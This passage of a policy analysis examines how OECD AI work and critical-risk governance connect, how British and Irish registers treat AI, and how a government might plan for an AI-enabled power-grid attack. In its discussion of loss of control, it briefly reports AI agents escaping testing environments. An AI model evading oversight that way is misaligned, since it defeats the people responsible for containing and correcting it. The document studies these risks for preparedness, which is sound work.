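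The OECD published the group's main report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD's summary, the report's ten policy priorities include clearer liability rules, "red lines" that certain uses of AI may not cross, investment in AI safety and adequate risk management procedures. These are mostly tasks for legislators, regulators, research funders and developers. The report also reviews what governments were already doing and where gaps remained.

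At the group's fifth meeting, on 25 June 2024, some members proposed studying how governments could prepare if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others replied that AGI already received too much attention and that the group should prioritise the risks with the best evidence. The OECD had published the Forum's seven-step framework six days before the meeting. The OECD opened the meeting to delegates from the Working Party on AI Governance and to its wider network of AI experts, but its account of who could attend does not mention the Forum.

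### AI at the Forum's 13th meeting

The Forum took up AI at its 13th meeting, on 1 and 2 February 2024. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and essential services from attack, gave the presentation. Its slides are in the OECD's *Breaking New Ground in the Assessment of Critical Risks* (2024). (The OECD's page on the meeting has "12th" in its web address but "13th" in its text, and the OECD lists the 12th meeting under December 2022.)

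CISA first cited an American government assessment that identified AI as a significant risk factor in foreign influence and disinformation, chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks. It then described its duties under President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. These included coordinating a risk assessment for each sector of critical infrastructure and testing AI tools that find and fix weaknesses in civilian government systems.

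The rest of the presentation dealt largely with AI as a tool for emergency agencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had used a deep learning model to estimate how severe the damage was after Hurricane Ian. It also used models to predict how many people would apply for assistance and how many staff a disaster would require. A pilot project used generative AI to help local governments write plans for reducing hazards, and the finance office was building a model to draft answers to budget questions.

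CISA's slides do not cover the possibility of people losing control of an AI system, or the OECD's AI Principles. For guidance on trustworthy AI, CISA relied on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its choice of topics follows from its remit, and slides from one national agency are weak evidence of what the other delegates thought. But the OECD's short account of the meeting has a similar focus, with delegates describing how people were using AI to worsen threats to infrastructure. Risk managers discussed AI at the meeting, and neither document records the OECD's AI staff taking part.

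### AI in the Forum's publications

Two publications in the Forum's field followed the AI Futures report. *Mapping emerging critical risks* (Polchar and Santamaria, 2024), published on 16 December, surveys new risks that could shape the future. It gives the misuse of AI and cyberattacks as examples of emerging threats, and also covers climate change, resource shortages and geopolitical tensions. The word "misuse" emphasises people who do harm with AI, while the AI Futures list also includes unintended harm from systems with badly chosen objectives.

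Santamaria was one of the OECD staff at the October 2022 workshop, so at least one person who heard the AI experts there later worked on critical risks. This personal link does not show that the two programmes planned the paper together.

*Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, the Forum's study of four countries, has a clearer connection to the AI programme. It must have come out after 14 November 2024, because it cites the AI Futures report. Its chapter on the seven-step framework presents the Expert Group on AI Futures as an example of good practice in the first step, identifying risks. A box describes the literature review and the survey, lists the ten risks and mentions some of the proposed policies.

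This is the most direct use of the AI programme's work in a Forum publication. It is still just a citation, and it covers only the first of the seven steps. The box does not assess whether any government has the authority, knowledge or resources to manage the ten risks, which is the third step. Elsewhere, the chapter describes AI as a tool for risk managers. Israel, for example, has experimented with machine learning to help detect emerging risks.

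In the executive summary of the second progress report on the 2014 Recommendation, the OECD lists AI with supply chain disruption, climate risks and hybrid threats among the risks that governments should understand better, so that they can identify where they need new powers to prevent harm. It also suggests that the Recommendation could expand to cover the risks and opportunities of emerging technologies. The concluding chapter makes a similar point about understanding emerging risks, but it singles out supply chains and climate and does not mention AI.

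### A shared initiative without a joint body

The best evidence of formal coordination is an initiative described in the OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*. The Strategic Foresight Unit leads it in partnership with the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, which supports the AI work, and the Public Governance Directorate, which staffs the Forum. The initiative includes both the Expert Group on AI Futures and the unit's support for the seven-step framework. The OECD also counts *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* among the Forum's contributions to the initiative. The October 2022 workshop was part of an initiative with the same name, except that it ended in "existential risks" instead of "transformations", so the two are probably the same project, renamed.

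The two programmes are therefore formally partners, and the Strategic Foresight Unit can pass ideas between them. But the relevant OECD committee still oversees each output. The AI Futures report went to the Working Party on AI Governance for review, while the Public Governance Committee oversaw the seven-step framework. So a paper on AI risk can be published without national risk managers having to agree to it.

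*Steering AI's Future*, by Perset and colleagues, credits four committees and the Strategic Foresight Unit as collaborators, but not the Forum or the Public Governance Committee above it. The Public Governance Directorate does its own work on AI, mainly on how governments use it. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (Dorner, 2025) examines that use in 11 government functions, one of which combines disaster risk management with law enforcement.

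The Forum has worked more closely with the OECD's Global Science Forum than with the AI programme. The OECD listed staff from both forums as the secretariat of an expert group that first met in December 2016 and included government scientists and a civil protection official. The public record shows no similar arrangement between the Forum and the AI programme, and no standing joint body.

It also shows no cross-references between the two Recommendations. The Council adopted the AI principles five years after the 2014 text, so the current revision of that text is the first opportunity to add a reference to them.

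The public record also has no Forum agendas for 2025 or 2026. These gaps do not prove there was no contact, because the AI Futures group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants from revealing who said what, and the Forum does not publish all its papers. The OECD marked the agenda of the June 2023 webinar "For Official Use", but a copy is public on a European Union website for civil protection specialists.

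## Whether frontier AI should be governed as a critical risk

The experts at the October 2022 workshop agreed that AI could produce critical risks, but they did not apply the OECD's definition of a critical risk. As of 2026, there is enough evidence to apply it to at least one danger, AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure. The published arguments about AI and emergency planning concern national risk governance in general, so applying them to the Forum is an inference.

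### The definition applied to AI

Frontier AI is a technology, whereas the examples in the 2014 definition are events or activities, such as earthquakes and organised crime. The OECD's definition of a hazard, any "natural or man-made source or cause of harm or difficulty", is broad enough to include a technology. In its 2026 consultation on the revised standard, the OECD also named technological developments as a possible origin of critical risks. But the 2014 definition works better for specific threats, because a government can estimate the likelihood of a particular harm but not of "frontier AI".

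Official evidence suggests that AI-powered cyberattacks meet the likelihood test. *Cyber chief* (2026), a statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns of such attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the think tank RUSI, the NCSC thinks attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale by 2028. The agency's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls an increase in attackers' speed, scale and efficiency "highly likely". ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agency thinks attackers are more likely to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. This fits the OECD's description of an emerging critical risk as a familiar one that is changing under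 new conditions. The evidence is weaker for frontier AI in particular, since attackers looking for known flaws may not need the most capable systems.

The disruption test is whether the consequences would matter nationally. In July 2026 the UK government added several cyber scenarios to its National Risk Register, the public version of its classified risk assessment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (2026), an attack on a water company's control systems has a 5–25% likelihood. It could cause up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties, cost hundreds of millions of pounds and take several months to recover from. The government rates that impact "moderate", the middle of its five levels, but the register lists national emergencies, so even a moderate entry is serious.

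The British figures measure different things. The NCSC considers AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure likely, but most of these may do limited damage. The register gives at most a one-in-four chance to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the water attack. Its scores also cover attacks by any method, so they do not show how much AI adds to the risk.

Loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight, is harder to classify. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) refers to recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. These incidents make a larger failure more plausible, but they do not establish the probability of one that disrupts a country. Under the 2014 Recommendation, governments should consider a risk's "plausibility" as well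 as its likelihood and impact. AI-enabled cyberattacks meet the definition of a critical risk on present evidence, and loss of control could meet it if a government accepts plausibility in place of a numerical estimate.

### AI in the British and Irish risk registers

The UK and Ireland include AI in their national risk assessments in different ways. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) separates acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods, from chronic risks, which do damage gradually over many years. It puts AI in the chronic group, with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Of the register's 95 entries, those the guide selects as most significant include cyberattacks and digital failure, but not AI itself.

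The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which has a chapter on AI, assesses chronic risks by a separate method, so AI does not get a score that officials can compare directly with the score for a pandemic or a flood. However, whenever the government updates the register, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI could cause it or make it worse. For example, the official responsible for the risk of cyberattacks on water companies must consider how AI affects that risk.

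When a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to including them. He replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the science department's own AI risk register already covered them. That gives the scenarios a place in government, but it does not put them alongside other national emergencies when ministers set priorities.

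The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) lists "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" as one of five technological risks, separately from cybersecurity. The OECD's *Country case study* describes this overview as almost annual, but The Irish Times' *No national risk assessment published for more than two years* (2026) reported in October that no newer edition had appeared, and that the prime minister, Micheál Martin, considered the 2024 one still valid. Two years is a long time for an assessment of AI. Listing AI also does not guarantee action, since the OECD found little strategic planning for emerging risks in Ireland.

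### The case for inclusion

If a government classes an AI threat as a critical risk, the 2014 Recommendation asks it to name who is responsible, set aside resources and hold regular drills. The voluntary reports that companies file under the Hiroshima process don't assign tasks or funding to anyone outside the company.

This contrast is an inference from the two OECD schemes, but other writers have called for similar public capacity. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), by the British research centres CETaS and CLTR, urged policymakers to build resilience to AI risks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for the Federation of American Scientists, Reddie, Stephenson and Lim recommend incident reporting, crisis response, backup systems and the ability to expand government capacity quickly in a crisis. They reason that even well-governed AI systems will sometimes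 fail, so governments should limit the harm each failure causes.

The Recommendation is not binding, and governments often identify risks without paying to reduce them. Still, the Recommendation has had some effect. In its second progress report, the OECD found that several adherents had used it to review legislation and to reorganise the institutions responsible for critical risks. Reorganisation settles who has to act, though it does not prove that a country is better prepared.

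Reddie and colleagues also point out that many public institutions deal with a single sector, while AI risks cut across sectors. Critical-risk governance is meant for such problems because it requires one national leader to align the priorities of different ministries. It does not always succeed. Ireland, for example, has had trouble with risks that cross departments.

The practical argument is that emergency managers will have to deal with AI failures anyway. If an AI agent disables a hospital network, the first calls will probably go to the hospital's technicians, the cyber agency and the emergency services. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.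 The government is also considering how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses, and whether to strengthen a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control.

### The case against, and the replies

Emergency managers have little influence over the companies that build frontier AI. Reddie and colleagues note that private companies play a larger role in AI than they did in nuclear weapons and the internet, which began inside government, and that this complicates regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan, a science minister, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute is the British body that works with developers on frontier risks. In October 2026 Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. This was an appeal, and an emergency agency would have even less power to stop a release.

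The same is true of several risks the OECD already includes. Emergency managers do not run chemical plants or catch terrorists, yet the 2014 definition covers industrial accidents and terrorist attacks. They plan for the consequences and work with the bodies responsible for prevention. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep regulating developers separately, but it does little to justify leaving AI out of emergency planning.

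General preparedness may make a separate entry for AI in a risk register unnecessary. The UK government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. A hospital's backup generator, for example, is useful whether a storm or a hacker cut the power. Adding AI to a register that already covers cyberattacks could also count the same danger twice and divide attention among more entries.

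General plans may not be enough because, according to the Cabinet Office, a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The cause also matters during the response, because engineers repairing damage from a cyberattack, unlike those repairing storm damage, need to know whether an attacker still has access and can undo the repairs. This supports adding AI to existing plans for cyberattacks and power cuts more than it supports a separate plan for AI. The British rule that risk owners must consider AI is one way to do this.

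Experts disagree about how dangerous AI could become. Reddie and colleagues describe three views. Some people think AI's abilities and risks are exaggerated, others see a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will adopt over decades, and others expect systems that humans may be unable to control. The Irish Times' *AI agents are hacking government agencies. It’s ‘really scary’ for cybersecurity* (2026) reported that experts were worried about AI's growing abilities but considered existential risk a "huge leap". Nobody knows enough to give human extinction a precise score in a risk register.

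But a government can plan for a cyberattack, which is worrying on all but the most dismissive view, without settling that dispute. The disagreement is a stronger objection to ranking loss of control, but leaving that risk out of the register still amounts to deciding that other risks deserve the money more. The British method may also favour leaving it out, because a reasonable worst-case scenario excludes extremes that analysts consider highly unlikely, and they disagree about which loss-of-control scenarios are unlikely.

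China's absence from the OECD limits what the organisation can achieve. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the NCSC considers China probably the best equipped to carry out AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure. An OECD standard will do little to restrain the Chinese government or Chinese companies. It can still help members protect themselves, because they can replace old equipment and rehearse for a power cut without an attacker's cooperation. China's absence matters much more for risks that members could reduce only by agreement with China, such as a race to develop more powerful systems.

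### Ranking a risk with an unknown probability

Critical-risk governance centres on ranking risks, normally by estimates of their likelihood and severity. Régis and colleagues, writing on the OECD.AI blog on 4 December 2026, explain why such estimates are unreliable for many AI risks. There is little historical evidence, the models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use. An analyst may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how many more attacks will follow across an economy. Policymakers also know less than AI companies do. They can act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence, which may arrive too late.

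The article presents the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide recommends that governments stop relying solely on predictions to find the best policy response. They should also make society more resilient, so that it copes better with harms nobody predicted. The article is not an official OECD position, but its three proposals have close counterparts in the OECD's 2014 text:

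- **Reduce vulnerabilities.** The Recommendation encourages spare capacity, diversification and backup systems in critical infrastructure.
- **Limit the spread of harm.** Governments should identify how critical systems depend on each other and how one failure could cause others.
- **Preserve the ability to adapt.** The Recommendation's provisions on flexible resources and "sense making" serve this purpose.

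The guide's approach therefore supports most of the Forum's method, but it could replace the use of probability to decide which risks deserve attention at all. A government that followed the guide would not exclude a plausible AI threat just because nobody could estimate its likelihood.

A government would still have to choose what to pay for, and a finance ministry cannot decide between generators and vaccines on the basis of resilience alone. Reddie and colleagues suggest favouring policies that work well across a range of possible futures. By that standard, backup power is a good investment, because it helps after a storm, an equipment failure or an attack. They also propose a small set of early-warning indicators, such as how long AI systems can work on their own, each tied to a decision. A government could then agree in advance to strengthen its defences when systems reach a certain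 level of ability, without first estimating the probability of a disaster.

Registers can also show how uncertain their estimates are. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK government puts the likelihood of a widespread digital outage at anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact at moderate to catastrophic. But the guide to the register plots the same risk as a single point on its chart. Officials who look only at the chart could easily overestimate how much the analysts know.

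Resilience is of limited use in the most extreme scenarios. A country can recover from a power cut and learn from it, but it could not adapt after a loss of control over AI that permanently removed its ability to act. Governments would have to rely on preventing such a loss, but emergency managers do not oversee AI developers.

### A large AI-enabled attack on a power grid

Suppose attackers use AI to find known flaws in old control equipment at hundreds of small power plants, then disable the plants together on a winter evening. An attack in Poland in December 2025 is a partial precedent. NESO, Britain's energy system operator, says it targeted "distributed energy resources", the small generating and storage sites spread across a grid. The UK and EU member states blamed Russia's security service. ABC News reports that 500,000 people could have lost electricity if the attack had succeeded,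 but does not mention any use of AI. The Polish case therefore helps in estimating the damage but not what AI would add.

The table applies the OECD's seven-step framework to this attack and lists the OECD AI tools that could help at each step, based on what each tool contains.

| Step | What OECD AI tools could contribute | What only the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Press reports of similar attacks, from the incidents monitor | Collect secret intelligence about attackers |
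| Assess it and share the findings | Developers' accounts of how they test for dangerous abilities, from the Hiroshima reports | Estimate the damage to its own grid and warn those affected |
| Find gaps in management | Examples of other countries' laws, from the OECD.AI policy database | Check its own legal powers, staff and equipment |
| Rank recommendations | Ways to make AI systems more secure, from the catalogue of tools | Weigh grid security against other national needs |
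| Run exercises | Details of past incidents, for a realistic scenario | Rehearse with grid operators and emergency services |
| Write a flexible plan | New company reports, as a reason to update it | Name the party responsible |
| Carry it out | Nothing substantial | Provide money, change the law and enforce it |

In the British case, the NCSC's warning would complete the first step. For the second, the UK government already expects that a total grid failure would instantly cut power to consumers without generators, and that water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would fail soon afterwards. It rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic. Analysts would have to judge how much AI raises the likelihood of an outage over two years, the period the UK uses for malicious risks because they change quickly. They should then share the result with water companies, hospitals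 and local authorities as well as the grid operator.

The third step would probably expose a gap that ordinary power-cut planning misses. A government may be able to give orders to an electricity company in an emergency but have no power to make an AI company hand over its records or block an attacker's account within the hour. Even with that power, it could not cut off attackers running a downloaded model on their own computers. The recommendations in the fourth step should therefore not depend on the developer's help. Replacing the vulnerable equipment and installing generators at hospitals would come before setting up a hotline to AI companies, though the hotline would be cheap and worth having.

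An exercise could test this ranking. Halfway through, the organisers might announce that the attackers had returned and shut down plants that engineers had just restarted. If the officials could not decide whether to keep reconnecting plants or isolate them, the government would know it needed clearer rules for restoring power during an attack. In the sixth step, it would put those rules into a plan and make someone responsible for revising it. Tests of new models by a body such as the AI Security Institute would be a better trigger for revisions than the Hiroshima reports, which arrive only once a year.

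In the last step, the finance ministry has to fund the new equipment and the energy regulator has to check that companies install it. Neither the OECD's AI staff nor the Forum can supply the money or the inspectors.
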